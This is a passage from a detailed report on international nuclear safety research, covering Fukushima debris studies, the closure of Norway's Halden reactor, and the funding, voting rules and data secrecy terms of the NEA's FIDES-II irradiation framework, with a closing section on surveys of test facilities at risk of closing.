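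The Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) reported that at ARC-F's final meeting, in January 2022, members were still discussing how the three accidents had progressed, what had caused the hydrogen explosions and how radioactivity had escaped. FACE took over this work and PreADES's work on debris. At FACE's first meeting, Japanese organisations presented the latest findings, including the contamination of the shield plugs, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Fukushima Daiichi accident nuclear safety project FACE begins* (2022). Canada, the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Sweden are among Japan's partners in the project.

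FACE also studies tiny uranium-containing particles that investigators have collected at the site. Their composition may show how hot the fuel became and what it reacted with. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, laboratories in different countries are preparing for larger pieces by analysing simulated debris and comparing their results. Because the simulated mixtures are known, this helps the laboratories check their methods before they analyse unknown ones.

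### Who controls the evidence

Japanese organisations collect the data from the site and share them with the other members of FACE through a password-protected area. Fuketa's presentation describes the NRA as the "single point of contact" for participating countries. The NRA was to listen to their requests and reflect them in the project. FACE was also meant to unify the efforts of the various Japanese bodies.

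A single contact helps foreign teams, which might otherwise have to approach a power company, a regulator and several research institutes separately. It also makes them depend on one national authority to tell them what evidence exists. Some of the shared material was already public. ARC-F's two databases contained information from the websites of Japanese organisations, so their main value was gathering it in one place.

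Japan has good reasons to keep control of the investigations. Only the people responsible for the site can decide when it is safe to send in a robot or remove a piece of concrete, and the investigations have to fit around the clean-up. The United States was in a similar position at TMI-2, where GPU Nuclear's schedule limited the sampling to 30 days.

Outside analysts can still use data that others have selected to simulate the accidents with their own codes, identify where the Japanese explanation does not fit the measurements, and ask for an inspection that would settle the question. About 90 experts attended FACE's first meeting, so new findings from the site reach many well-informed people. But like the members at Halden, these experts depend on the host for the original measurements, whereas the laboratories that examined steel from TMI-2 could repeat the measurements on the metal itself.

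Very little fuel debris from Fukushima has been available to share. TEPCO removed the first piece, weighing about 0.7 grams, from Unit 2 in November 2024, and a second, weighing about 0.2 grams, in April 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency examined the first sample and confirmed that it contained uranium. TEPCO estimates that the three reactors contain about 880 tonnes of debris, so two fragments from one place cannot show what the rest is like. The shipments planned from TMI-2's single core in 1987 were several thousand times heavier than these two fragments.

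FACE was close to its halfway point in January 2024, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Experts discuss insights from the Fukushima Daiichi accident and fuel debris analyses* (2024), so it would end around 2026. The agency's *Shaping future research on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant accident* (2025) reports that FACE members met in Daejeon, South Korea, in May 2025 and began to discuss what research should follow. Two months later, TEPCO said that large-scale debris removal would begin in fiscal year 2037 at the earliest. Any successor to FACE will therefore have to rely for years on small samples, robot inspections and calculations.

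## The closure of Halden and the network of reactors that followed

In March 2018 a safety valve failed at the Halden reactor, and IFE shut it down. The operating licence was due to expire in 2020, and IFE was already reviewing whether it could afford to apply for another. On 27 June its board decided not to apply and to keep the reactor shut, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NEA spent the next three years assembling a network of reactors to replace Halden.

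### The decision to close

IFE announced in *IFE decides to close the Halden Reactor, but continues nuclear research activities* (2018) that it had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear work over seven years, mainly because of the market for the reactor's services. In 2018 it needed extraordinary funding from the Norwegian government. The government was helping to pay for waste and dismantling, but IFE could not count on government support for further operation. As a self-owning foundation, IFE also had no parent body to cover a large loss.

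According to newsinenglish.no, Olav Fjell, the board's chair, told the broadcaster NRK that running the reactor would become more demanding and expensive, while income would probably not rise much. The employees' representatives on the board voted against closure, and staff had hoped for at least a postponement. About 130 of IFE's 650 employees worked with the reactor, but IFE planned no redundancies. The falsified fuel tests did not affect the decision, because employees did not report them to management until 2019.

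The environmental group Bellona (2018) had opposed the reactor for about 30 years on safety and financial grounds. In October 2016 a small leak of radioactive iodine forced staff to evacuate, and IFE was slow to inform the radiation authorities, though it later apologised. Bellona compared a build-up of hydrogen in the core with the one at Fukushima. The comparison seems exaggerated, since the leak injured nobody and did no environmental damage outside the site, but the late report was a real failing.

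Bellona's financial argument was stronger, and the board largely shared it. The reactor was attracting fewer paying customers and was losing several million dollars despite state grants. It would have needed $18 million in new revenue the next year to stay solvent. Halden had also produced about 10 of Norway's 17 tons of spent fuel. The government expected that dismantling the country's two research reactors and storing their waste would cost about $1.5 billion, and that the state would pay most of it.

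The reactor's users argued that nobody could easily replace it. IFE acknowledged that many countries regarded it as a strategic asset. Test reactors in France, Japan and Canada (OSIRIS, JMTR and NRU) had also shut within a few years, and NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)* warns that rebuilding a lost capability can be extremely slow and costly. Some commercial customers did have alternatives. Lightbridge, an American fuel developer, moved its planned tests from Halden to the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*. Regulators that wanted loss-of-coolant tests on used fuel had far fewer options. The lack of alternatives was a good reason for somebody to keep such a reactor running, but it did not explain why IFE should bear the losses.

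### Shared experiments, unshared risk

The member countries financed Halden's joint programme for three years at a time, and Norway, as the host, paid about 30% of the cost. Each renewal let the members adjust their research and spending, but IFE never had more than three years of assured income for a reactor whose costs stretched over decades.

The members paid for experiments, and IFE had to find the money for repairs, replacement parts and any improvements the regulator demanded. Contracts with individual customers brought in extra income, but that income was shrinking.

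Future costs were probably a greater obstacle than the losses, which averaged about €2.6 million a year and look manageable for 19 countries. The fees for Halden's replacement come to about €4.5 million a year, and the NEA meant them to be in line with what members had paid at Halden. If Bellona's figure is right, the reactor needed $18 million in new money in one year, more than the members were likely to be paying annually for their experiments.

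A state guarantee would have solved IFE's problem, but Norway has no nuclear power stations, so its taxpayers would have carried the risk of research that mainly served other countries. The members could have offered a guarantee instead, but a three-year programme did not oblige them to.

Norway's state decommissioning agency, Norwegian Nuclear Decommissioning, took over the site. It applied in December 2022 for a licence to own and operate the country's nuclear facilities, and its licence for Halden took effect on 1 April 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Transfer of Halden licence completed*. The agency may send used fuel back to customers who have agreed to take it, but Norway must manage the rest of the clean-up.

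### From one reactor to several

The search for alternatives began before the closure. In January 2018 the NEA held a workshop in Paris on support for fuel and materials experiments, and it held three more after the board's decision. According to the NEA, its Director-General, Magwood, later described the idea that came out of the workshops as bringing the world's remaining facilities "together under one umbrella".

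The Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES) started in March 2021 with 27 organisations from 12 countries and the European Commission. It consists of joint experimental programmes, most of which use a single reactor. A core group of interested organisations proposes each programme, steers it and pays a substantial part of its cost. All members pay fees that help cover the rest, and all members receive the data. For 2024–2027, fees of about €13 million support work worth about €30 million.

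The NEA's original plan (2019) listed three proposals as the most mature. Belgium would heat fuel until it began to melt, the Czech Republic would test new cladding, and Russia would simulate loss-of-coolant accidents. The Russian reactor, MIR.M1, was the closest substitute for Halden's loss-of-coolant tests and had a maximum power of 100 megawatts, four times Halden's. *Research into VVER fuel rods behavior under LOCA conditions* (2019), the proposal from the reactor's operator, RIAR, describes MIR.M1 as a special-purpose reactor for testing fuel in separate water loops under normal and accident conditions.

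RIAR ran one test, on 6 February 2022, with the Russian fuel maker TVEL and France's IRSN as partners. It used high-burnup fuel containing gadolinium, which absorbs neutrons and lets a reactor run longer between refuellings. Instruments recorded the moment the rod failed, according to the NEA (2023). Laboratory staff were then to find out how much of the fuel had broken up and escaped, which had become an urgent question after Halden's 2006 test. This work was scheduled for the end of 2022, according to the NEA's page on the test, but the page includes no findings.

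Russia invaded Ukraine less than three weeks after the test. The OECD's governing body suspended Russia from the NEA with effect from 11 May 2022, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The remaining members set up a second framework, FIDES-II, which took effect on 3 October and took over money and activities from the first, but not the Russian programme.

NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)* (2022) lists four programmes for the first term. Because the framework does not depend on one facility, its members could write a ten-year plan in 2023 that started from their research needs rather than one reactor's capabilities. They then expanded the work to nine programmes for the April 2024 to March 2027 term. The table combines the plans in NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* with progress reported up to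 April 2026.

| Programme | Reactor | Purpose | Status or latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2M | BR2, Belgium | Raise the power of used fuel slowly until its centre starts to melt | Dummy rod tested by September 2025, fuel tests to follow |
| HERA | TREAT, United States; NSRR, Japan | Expose fuel to sudden bursts of power | Six tests on fresh fuel, first on high-burnup fuel in May 2025 |
| LOC-HBu | TREAT, United States | Simulate loss-of-coolant accidents with high-burnup fuel | Four tests planned by March 2026 |
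| INCA | LVR-15, Czech Republic | Measure slow deformation of new cladding materials | First irradiation finished November 2023, second planned until early 2027 |
| MCA-ATF | Temelín power station, Czech Republic | Age chromium-coated cladding in a commercial reactor | Irradiation planned from September 2025 to June 2028 |
| ATOMIC | ATR, United States | Test new fuels in small capsules | First batch finished by April 2026 |
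| INCREASE | MITR, United States | Measure how stress in steel relaxes during irradiation | First data planned for July 2025 |
| INCREASE, phase 2 | HFR, Netherlands | Repeat some of these measurements and add 3D-printed steels | Final design planned for third quarter of 2026 |
| HITEC | HFR, Netherlands | Load metals at 650 °C until they break | Full report planned for second quarter of 2027 |

The two phases of INCREASE will test some of the same materials in reactors with different mixes of fast and slow neutrons, so researchers can compare the results directly, which they could not do with a single reactor like Halden. Equipment can also move around the network. For INCA's second test rig, MELODIE-II, engineers adapted a device designed for OSIRIS to fit the Czech reactor. They intend to use the technique later in a new French reactor, Jules Horowitz.

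### The first high-burnup test in TREAT

HERA studies accidents in which the chain reaction suddenly speeds up, for example because a control rod shoots out of the core. The power surges for a fraction of a second, and the hot pellets expand and press against the cladding.

Researchers in France and Japan had already run such tests on fuel with a burnup above 60 megawatt-days per kilogram. Most of these tests used older, heavily corroded cladding and bursts lasting 5 to 30 milliseconds, whereas a burst in a commercial reactor would probably last 30 to 80 milliseconds. Corroded cladding cracks more easily. Short bursts also make cracking more likely, because the pellets expand before the cladding has warmed up and become more ductile. The older tests may therefore make modern fuel look more fragile than it is. HERA's partners want to measure the effect of burst length and find out how much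 margin newer cladding provides.

The HERA project began with six tests on fresh fuel, four in Idaho and two in Japan. On 14 May 2025, Idaho National Laboratory ran the project's first test on fuel from a power station in its TREAT reactor, according to NEA's *HERA project performs its first high burnup test*. The fuel came from a shipment of 25 used rods that the laboratory had received the year before under an agreement between the state of Idaho and the federal government. The US Department of Energy's *National Lab Conducts First-Ever High Burnup U.S. Fuel Safety Test* (2025) calls the experiment the first of its kind in the United States.

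The NEA reports that about 100 people saw the instrument readings at a members' meeting that autumn. Neither the NEA nor the Department of Energy has announced whether the cladding failed, so the test currently gives outsiders better evidence that Idaho can handle such experiments than that modern cladding is stronger.

It is also one of a series that is running late. The 2024 programme called for four high-burnup HERA tests by September 2025 and four LOC-HBu tests by March 2026, all in TREAT. According to the NEA, the latest high-burnup results from the reactor at the next members' meeting, in April 2026, were from only the second test. The NEA does not specify which programme that test belonged to. The reactor is probably not the cause of the delay, because it has run about 20 fuel tests a year since it restarted in 2017. Used power-station fuel is much harder to transport, cut and fit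 with instruments than fresh fuel.

The calculations have gone faster. More than ten organisations took part in each of three exercises, which modelled the P2M, HERA and LOC-HBu experiments. The P2M exercise took place before anyone had melted any fuel and, according to the NEA (2023), helped participants see which measurements would most improve their models. A wrong or uncertain prediction at this stage is useful if the operators can still adjust the instruments.

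### Delays in melting the fuel

P2M is one of the most direct replacements for Halden's work because the first part of each test resembles two earlier test series there. The operators of the Belgian reactor will raise the power of a used fuel rod in steps until 10 to 15% of the fuel has melted along its centre. They want to confirm that the cladding stays intact, which would show how much margin a power station has when its fuel runs unusually hot for a long time.

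The partners originally planned the first irradiation for summer 2023. They later revised the schedule, and in 2023 the board added a checkpoint at which it would reconsider whether to continue. The dates have slipped further since the 2024 programme:

| Test | 2024 programme | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy rod with tungsten pellets | Irradiation report by November 2024 | Test finished 21 September 2025 |
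| Used fuel, without melting | Irradiation report by June 2025 | Test planned by May 2026 |
| First melting test | Irradiation report by March 2026 | Test planned for end of 2026 |
| Second melting test | After March 2027 | Test planned for early 2028 |

The later dates are from NEA's *Power to Melt and Maneuverability project*, which mentions a skill that had fallen out of use but does not explain the delay. Each test needs a short instrumented rod made from used fuel, like those Halden's staff made. Technicians at the CEA's Cadarache laboratory had last made one about 15 years earlier, for OSIRIS. When a network shares out a closed laboratory's work, the new hosts may need years to learn or relearn it.

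### What the network has replaced

FIDES has restored much of what members valued at Halden apart from the reactor, including shared data, regular meetings and a joint say in the research. It also covers subjects, such as sudden bursts of power, that need a different kind of reactor from Halden's. By mid-2025, eight reactors had irradiated samples for its members.

FIDES replaces Halden less completely for long experiments with instruments inside the fuel. Halden's staff handled every stage of these experiments, whereas FIDES divides the work between laboratories, sometimes in different countries. The FIDES-II agreement describes INCREASE as only partly restoring the testing capability lost with Halden.

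The biggest gap is in loss-of-coolant tests. Halden's last series ended in 2017, and MIR contributed one test before the members lost access to it. The NEA's 2019 plan also included tests in CABRI, a French reactor, but these are not among the nine current programmes. That leaves TREAT, which also hosts HERA's high-burnup tests. The members therefore again depend heavily on one reactor for accident experiments, and a long shutdown of TREAT would halt most of them.

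Many of the other reactors are old. The Belgian and Dutch reactors and the Czech LVR-15 were all more than 60 years old in 2024, according to figures in *Jules Horowitz Reactor (JHR) status as of early 2025* (Bignan, Chauvin and colleagues, 2025). FIDES also does not remove the financial weakness that closed Halden, because operators remain responsible for their own facilities and liabilities. But the Belgian and Czech work continued when the members lost MIR.

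### Waiting for Jules Horowitz

The CEA is building a new 100-megawatt test reactor, Jules Horowitz, at Cadarache to succeed OSIRIS. It will be able to run up to 20 experiments at once. Construction began in 2009, and in its *Status Report 2025* (2026) the JHR Consortium expects the reactor to start in 2032. Workers had finished half of the electromechanical installation by the end of 2025 and still had most of the reactor's 1,600 kilometres of cable to lay. Bignan and colleagues at the CEA gave a range from the end of 2032 to the middle of 2034. Even a 2032 start would come 14 years after the decision to close Halden.

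Loss-of-coolant tests will start even later, because the device for them, LORELEI, is not part of the first set of equipment and should follow a few years after the reactor starts. In 2025 the CEA proposed studying how its design might change to meet the needs of power companies and fuel makers. The new reactor is therefore unlikely to fill this gap before the mid-2030s.

Funding problems could delay it further. According to the French senators Rapin and Somon (2026) in *Nucléaire de demain*, the estimated construction cost has risen from €500 million to €6.1 billion. They found that the government's use of earmarked tax revenue since 2025 had made the medium-term financing plan harder to follow. They want the government to publish a stable multi-year plan and the European Union to resume its funding.

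The fourteen partners in the reactor's consortium contribute money or equipment to its construction and get access to it in return. Equipment from partners can cause problems. Spain supplied the main heat exchangers, for example, and a contractor has since had to replace their tube bundles.

The CEA now wants the partners to pay part of the running costs every year and to contribute more towards finishing the reactor. In October 2025 they agreed on a method for the annual payments, and the CEA planned to propose a revised agreement in 2026. Annual payments would give the operator income that did not depend on winning enough customers for each round of experiments. IFE had no such income at Halden. However, a contribution to normal running costs would still not cover a major repair.

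### The term from April 2027

The FIDES-II agreement lasts until 31 March 2027, and the members can extend it again only by unanimous written approval. In October 2025 they decided that proposals for the next term should compete. Technical advisers ranked the proposals, and the governing board chose between several possible programmes based on the ranking at its meeting in Mol, Belgium, in April 2026. The NEA's account of the meeting does not name the experiments the board selected.

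Some work will run into the next term in any case. P2M's second melting test is due in early 2028 and will need money from that term. One set of cladding samples is due to stay in the Temelín reactor until June 2028, and laboratories expect to keep examining samples from the reactor until 2032. INCA's final reports are due at the end of 2029, but the members have already budgeted for them in the current term.

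## Who pays, who decides and who owns the results

Members of the NEA's FIDES-II chose their next experiments under an agreement that is available in the Czech government's public register of contracts. The agreement covers 28 organisations from 14 countries and the European Commission, and lists what each pays. It is better evidence of what members promise one another than insiders' accounts are, but it cannot show how they behave in meetings.

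### Who does what

A governing board runs the framework, and each of the 28 parties has one seat on it. Each party can also send an expert to the technical advisory group, which reviews proposals and gives recommendations but does not make decisions.

The core group that proposes an experimental programme must include the programme's operating agent. The group's members sign a separate contract among themselves and contribute money, materials or facility time beyond their normal fees. In HERA, which exposes fuel to sudden bursts of power, the core group consists of the US Department of Energy, the NRC, Westinghouse, France's IRSN and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Westinghouse provides access to high-burnup fuel.

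A party without a reactor can therefore object to a programme but cannot start one unless a reactor's operator joins it.

### Consensus, money and vetoes

The board tries to decide by consensus, which it reaches if nobody objects before a deadline, so silence counts as agreement. If somebody objects, the proposal needs the approval of parties that contribute at least two thirds of the framework's money, and silence then counts against it. Some decisions need unanimity, meaning every board member must approve in writing.

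| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start, change or end an experimental programme | Consensus, or two thirds of the money |
| Divide existing money between programmes | Consensus, or two thirds of the money |
| Set the secrecy period or approve a publication | Consensus, or two thirds of the money |
| Admit a new party | Unanimity |
| Change what the parties pay | Unanimity |
| Change the framework's purpose | Unanimity |
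| Amend or end the agreement | Written approval of all parties |

The members that pay the most can thus redirect money already promised, but they cannot make anyone pay more. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which pays €70,000 over two terms, has the same veto over fees as the NRC, which pays €3.8 million.

This protects small members, but it also makes it hard to raise money quickly. The emergency reserve for 2024–2027 is only €200,000. An overrun of just over 5% on the framework's share of P2M, the fuel-melting programme, would use it up. The LOFT project had a funding gap of millions of dollars and closed it largely by leaving the analysis to its members.

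### Who can block a decision

The parties' contributions for 2021–2027 total €27.10 million. A contested proposal needs the support of parties contributing at least two thirds of that, or €18.07 million, so parties contributing more than €9.03 million can block it.

| Members from | Contributions, € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.04 | 22.3% |
| France | 5.11 | 18.9% |
| Japan | 4.54 | 16.7% |
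| United Kingdom | 1.54 | 5.7% |
| Finland | 1.26 | 4.7% |
| Switzerland | 1.24 | 4.6% |
| Germany | 1.20 | 4.4% |
| South Korea | 1.06 | 3.9% |
| Sweden | 0.97 | 3.6% |
| Spain | 0.92 | 3.4% |
| Czech Republic | 0.81 | 3.0% |
| Belgium | 0.80 | 2.9% |
| Netherlands | 0.75 | 2.8% |
| Hungary | 0.67 | 2.5% |
| European Commission | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **27.10** | **100%** |

No country's members can block a decision alone, but the members from any two of the United States, France and Japan can. The smallest such pair, France and Japan, accounts for €9.65 million. All three countries together account for 58% of the money, so they need members from at least two other countries to pass a decision. The agreement does not specify how to calculate the total, but these results are the same if only one of the two terms counts.

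However, members from the same country do not have to vote together. The NRC regulates the power companies that fund the American research institute EPRI, and the NRC and EPRI could easily disagree.

Not all joint projects weight votes by financial contribution. *NRC Participation in OECD Cooperative Project on Reactor Vessel Lower Head Failure* (Travers, 1999), a paper sent to the NRC's commissioners, includes a draft agreement for the Sandia tests on model reactor vessels. The draft gave each of the eight signatories one vote and required two thirds of the votes cast for a decision. The United States was to pay $1 million of the $1.875 million budget but had the same single vote as the others, though it kept a veto over test safety and insurance. The Czech, Finnish and Swedish members, who were to pay $63,000 between them, could together have blocked a decision.

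Equal votes make a project more attractive to small countries, but a country that pays half the cost may want more control. FIDES-II uses weighted votes on spending and equal vetoes on the terms of membership, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### Regulators, industry and research bodies

Sorting the same contributions by type of organisation gives three almost equal groups:

| Group | Parties | € million | Share |
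|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and their technical support organisations | NRC (United States), NRA (Japan), ENSI and PSI (Switzerland), GRS (Germany), IRSN (France) | 9.21 | 34.0% |
| Industry | EDF and Framatome (France), CRIEPI and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan), EPRI (United States), Westinghouse (Sweden), KHNP and KEPCO Nuclear Fuel (South Korea), ALVEL (Czech Republic) | 9.29 | 34.3% |
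| Research bodies and government departments | SCK CEN (Belgium), CVŘ and ÚJV Řež (Czech Republic), economy ministry (Finland), CEA (France), EK (Hungary), JAEA (Japan), KAERI (South Korea), NRG (Netherlands), CIEMAT (Spain), NNL (United Kingdom), Department of Energy (United States), Joint Research Centre (European Commission) | 8.61 | 31.8% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI, and the research institute PSI pay a single joint contribution. Counting it as research would reduce the regulators' share to 29%. EPRI and CRIEPI are research institutes, but they belong with industry because they serve power companies. Counting them as research would reduce industry's share to 23%.

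As classified here, the regulators could block a decision if they all voted together, but they would exceed the required amount by less than €0.2 million. Industry could do the same by a similarly small margin, but the research bodies and government departments could not.

### What the contributions leave out

Core groups also contribute to their own programmes, and the €27.1 million excludes these contributions. Of the roughly €30 million of work planned for 2024–2027, the framework's budget covers €16.1 million, including money left over from the first term. Core groups provide the rest, nearly half, which is close to the share hosts typically pay in other joint projects.

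Not counting this extra money, the hosts receive more from the framework than they pay in, but what they receive covers only part of the cost of the tests, and they also have to keep their reactors running. Four programmes run mainly in American reactors receive €12.2 million, which is half of the framework's spending on experiments and twice what the American members pay in. The two Czech programmes receive €4.7 million, while the Czech members pay €0.8 million.

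Members from Britain, Germany and Finland host none of the nine programmes. For them, FIDES-II is mainly a way to buy data from other countries' reactors, with a say in which data to buy.

Most of the money goes to fuel tests. The members expected this because fuel tests are more complex, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *FIDES-II Strategic Plan* (2023). About 15% of the money for experiments goes to structural materials, such as the steel inside a reactor.

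The NEA's secretariat costs €2.04 million over the two terms, or 7.5% of contributions. Its share was under 2% in the draft budget for the Sandia tests, but that project had one laboratory and one set of experiments. Co-ordinating 28 parties and several reactors costs more. Members also pay for their own staff time and travel.

A host can end up paying more than it planned. In August 1998, NRC staff expected to pay $0.6 million of a $2 million budget for the Sandia project. In March 1999, Travers put the American share at about $1 million of a slightly smaller budget. After a budget cut, the commissioners had made the tests conditional on OECD support, but the staff committed money before the agreement was ready in order to keep the facility and its team active.

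### Who owns the results, and for how long they stay secret

The core group jointly owns the results of its programme. The other parties may use them only for "internal research and development purposes". The agreement does not specify whether these purposes include licensing. Under a strict reading, a regulator outside the core group could study a result but might need permission to base a public decision on it. All 28 parties jointly own anything the framework produces outside the individual programmes. The NEA keeps a copy of everything.

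Parties must keep the results confidential for a period that the board sets. If the board sets none, the period ends on 3 October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect. During the period, a party needs the board's written approval to publish a result or show it to an outsider who is not on an agreed list. The outsider must also sign a confidentiality agreement. After the period ends, NEA member countries can get the results on request, but this does not make the results public.

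NEA describes three years of secrecy as typical for joint projects, but that period begins when a project is complete. If FIDES-II ended as scheduled in March 2027, its results would stay secret until March 2030 under the typical rule, only 18 months less than under the nine-year default.

A fixed date also means that some results stay secret longer than others. Results from 2023 could stay secret for eight years, while INCA's final reports, due at the end of 2029, would be secret for less than two. The last results on cladding from Temelín, expected in 2032, might never be secret.

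Members receive the data with no guarantee of accuracy or completeness, and rely on them at their own risk. This is a significant gap, given the falsified tests at Halden. The members have begun discussing quality checks, but the agreement gives them no claim against a laboratory whose measurements turn out to be wrong.

### How firm the promises are

A party can leave on six months' notice. It then drops out of every experiment, keeps access to the results produced up to that point and remains bound by the secrecy rules. A party that breaks its obligations has 60 days after a formal warning to correct the breach, or it counts as having withdrawn.

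The parties commit to fees for a three-year term, but their funding also depends on yearly decisions by their parliaments or management. A party that cannot get the money and finds no alternative has to withdraw. The NRC's contribution for 2024–2027 is about €2 million, ten times the emergency reserve. If the NRC left, the other parties would not automatically have to cover the loss, and raising their fees would require unanimous agreement.

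The agreement also states that it "does not constitute an international agreement". The signatories are organisations designated by their governments, including private companies. French law applies unless the parties to a dispute choose otherwise, and they can go to arbitration only if they all agree. The draft for the Sandia project, by contrast, required arbitration, and the President of the International Court of Justice would choose the arbitrators if the parties could not.

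These loose terms allowed the agreement to take effect as soon as two parties had signed, and they let a regulator and a fuel company join on the same basis.

### Why pay if the data will be free?

An NEA member country such as Canada or Italy could stay out of FIDES-II, pay nothing and ask for the results in 2031. If too many countries did this, FIDES-II would not have enough money to produce results.

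However, a regulator that has to judge an application for higher-burnup fuel in 2027 cannot wait four more years for the data. Non-members also have no say in the tests, whereas the NEA says members can change a programme even while it is running. Members' staff hear the discussions about what went wrong in an experiment, which a data file may not record.

Joining late does not necessarily save money. A group of South Korean organisations joined FIDES-II shortly before the second term began, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Members of NEA Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES-II) meet in Amsterdam* (2024). The list of contributions shows €528,400 from them for each term, so they apparently had to pay in full for the first term, which was almost over when they joined.

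These are good reasons to join for a country with urgent questions, but weaker ones for a country with no decision to make soon, and some such countries probably wait. Their use of old data costs the members almost nothing, and may prevent an accident that would harm everyone. The more serious problem is that too few organisations pay for new work. In its 2024 summary, the NEA reports that some government bodies fund most of the joint safety projects and doubt that they can support more. Keeping data secret for longer would do little to solve this problem, and would keep useful safety data from more people.

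### Regulators and companies in the same project

The same summary recommends finding more industry partners but warns that conflicts of interest and the disclosure of data will need attention. Companies in FIDES-II already help pay for and choose tests that could lead to stricter limits on their own products. For instance, the core group that proposed P2M included two research bodies and the power company EDF, but no regulator. Regulators and companies also appear together in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (2024) list of organisations for Halden's human and organisational project, which includes Britain's nuclear regulator, EDF, Rolls-Royce and Sellafield.

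There are good reasons to include companies. They own the used fuel that regulators want to test, and they profit from keeping fuel in the reactor for longer, so it is fair that they pay. The regulators in the project receive the same data as the companies and can analyse them with their own codes, so the companies cannot hide a result from them. If regulators relied on companies' private tests, they would know much less about how the tests were done.

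The voting rules would let the industry members, acting together, stop a regulator from publishing a result before the secrecy period ends. They could also block a proposed experiment, and members might never propose experiments on unwelcome questions. Either would be hard for outsiders to detect because there would be no test data.

Regulators can protect themselves by keeping some money for their own tests, as the NRC did when it paid for the Studsvik tests after Halden's 2006 result. They should also be more careful about sharing conclusions than sharing measurements. The 2010 report on the Halden result, to which companies contributed, was slightly too reassuring. This does not prove that the companies influenced its conclusions, but a regulator should form its own view before signing a joint report.

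### Is FIDES-II typical?

FIDES-II is much larger than most joint projects. The older figures below come from NEA News and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | Period | Budget, € million | Per year, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 2009–2011 | 43 | 14.3 |
| Cabri, bursts of power in fuel | 2000–2015 | 74 | About 5 |
| FIDES-II, contributions only | 2021–2027 | 27.1 | 4.5 |
| PRISME-2, fire | 2011–2016 | 7 | 1.4 |
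| Sandia Fuel Project, overheating fuel assemblies | 2009–2012 | 4 | 1.3 |
| PKL-2, cooling circuits | 2008–2011 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| ROSA-2, cooling circuits | 2009–2012 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Behaviour of Iodine Project, second phase | 2011–2014 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Databases of plant events cost even less, at roughly €40,000 to €120,000 a year. Including the core groups' money, FIDES-II's work in 2024–2027 costs about €10 million a year. This is still less than Halden's budget, which included control-room research that FIDES-II does not do.

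FIDES-II has one board and one budget, but its individual programmes are closer in size to ordinary NEA joint projects. Each receives between about €0.5 million and €6.2 million from the framework, with an average of €2.7 million. In 2012, NEA put the average joint project at about €4 million and the range at roughly €1 million to €9 million, excluding Halden, LOFT and Cabri.

Industry makes up a larger share of FIDES-II than usual, with nine of its 28 parties, whereas the average project had 15 participants, two of them from industry. The conflict of interest is therefore probably sharper than in most projects. Many of the basic terms are likely to be more typical of other projects, because the CSNI's 2002 guidelines led to a standard form of agreement, although each project can vary the details.

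## Surveys of test facilities at risk of closing

Joint projects can also keep a threatened facility open, because the members' money helps pay for its staff and upkeep. The CSNI cannot save every facility, so it has asked groups of senior experts to identify which ones matter most and which are likely to close. Three of these groups published surveys, in 2001, 2007 and 2021.

### How the experts choose

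The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2001) started from unsolved safety problems. For each of about 97 technical issues, it assessed how much the issue mattered for safety, whether enough was already known to settle it, and whether settling it required a facility. It gave priority to facilities that were under threat and could help with an urgent issue. It also favored facilities that were flexible and that no other industry would pay for, and set a minimum size of $1 million.

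A 2007 survey, the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2007), turned these judgements into a score. The experts rated three things for each issue:

| What the experts rated | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for safety | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Existing knowledge | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| What the facility can contribute | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A facility's total score is the sum of its scores for all the issues it could study. Each of those scores is the product of three numbers, which rate the issue's importance, the existing knowledge about it, and the facility's suitability for studying it. The knowledge rating is higher when less is known, because research is then worth more. For example, a burst steam generator tube is important but well understood, so a rig well suited to studying it scores 1.0 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. Breaks in components other than pipes are less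 important but poorly understood, so the same rig scores 0.6 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.6 for them.

Among 13 facilities for studying cooling, the Canadian rig RD-14M scored highest, at 3.1. LSTF and PKL each scored 2.9, while PANDA in Switzerland scored only 1.9. Yet PANDA was the one the experts asked the CSNI to save. Their formula gives higher scores to facilities that can study many issues, even if another facility can study the same ones. PANDA and PUMA, an American rig, were the only large models of boiling-water reactors, and both were likely to close within two years. LSTF was an alternative to PKL. The experts were right not to follow the scores mechanically, but the final choice therefore still rested on their judgement.

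That judgement was not entirely independent. The 2001 group ranked PANDA as its top priority, and two of its 15 members worked for PSI, the Swiss institute that runs PANDA. Operators know best what their facilities can do, but they also have a reason to judge them essential.

The CSNI set up the most recent group in June 2017. In the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021), the group did not repeat the scoring because the safety issues had hardly changed. It focused on unique, versatile facilities that would cost more than €5 million to replace and might close within about three years. According to the NEA's *Senior Expert Group on Safety Research / Support Facilities*, the group was supposed to finish within two years, but the report took about four. Its table of threatened facilities covers 2019–21, so much of that period had passed by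 the time the report was published.

### From the 2001 survey to SETH

The French rig BETHSY finished its programme while the first group was writing its report, and the experts removed it from their list. They named three other cooling rigs likely to close within two years, in order of priority: PANDA, PKL and SPES, an Italian model of a pressurised-water reactor. The experts argued that each had at least one important feature that no other rig could replace, and that checking codes required rigs of several sizes.

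The experts recommended a joint programme using PKL, PANDA and SPES. The CSNI responded with SETH (SESAR Thermal-hydraulics), which began in 2001. SESAR is the NEA's abbreviation for its senior expert groups. PKL's tests dealt with water that had lost its boron, and PANDA's with the movement of gases in a containment. SPES did not take part because its host country did not support it, and a joint project could not replace the host's contribution.

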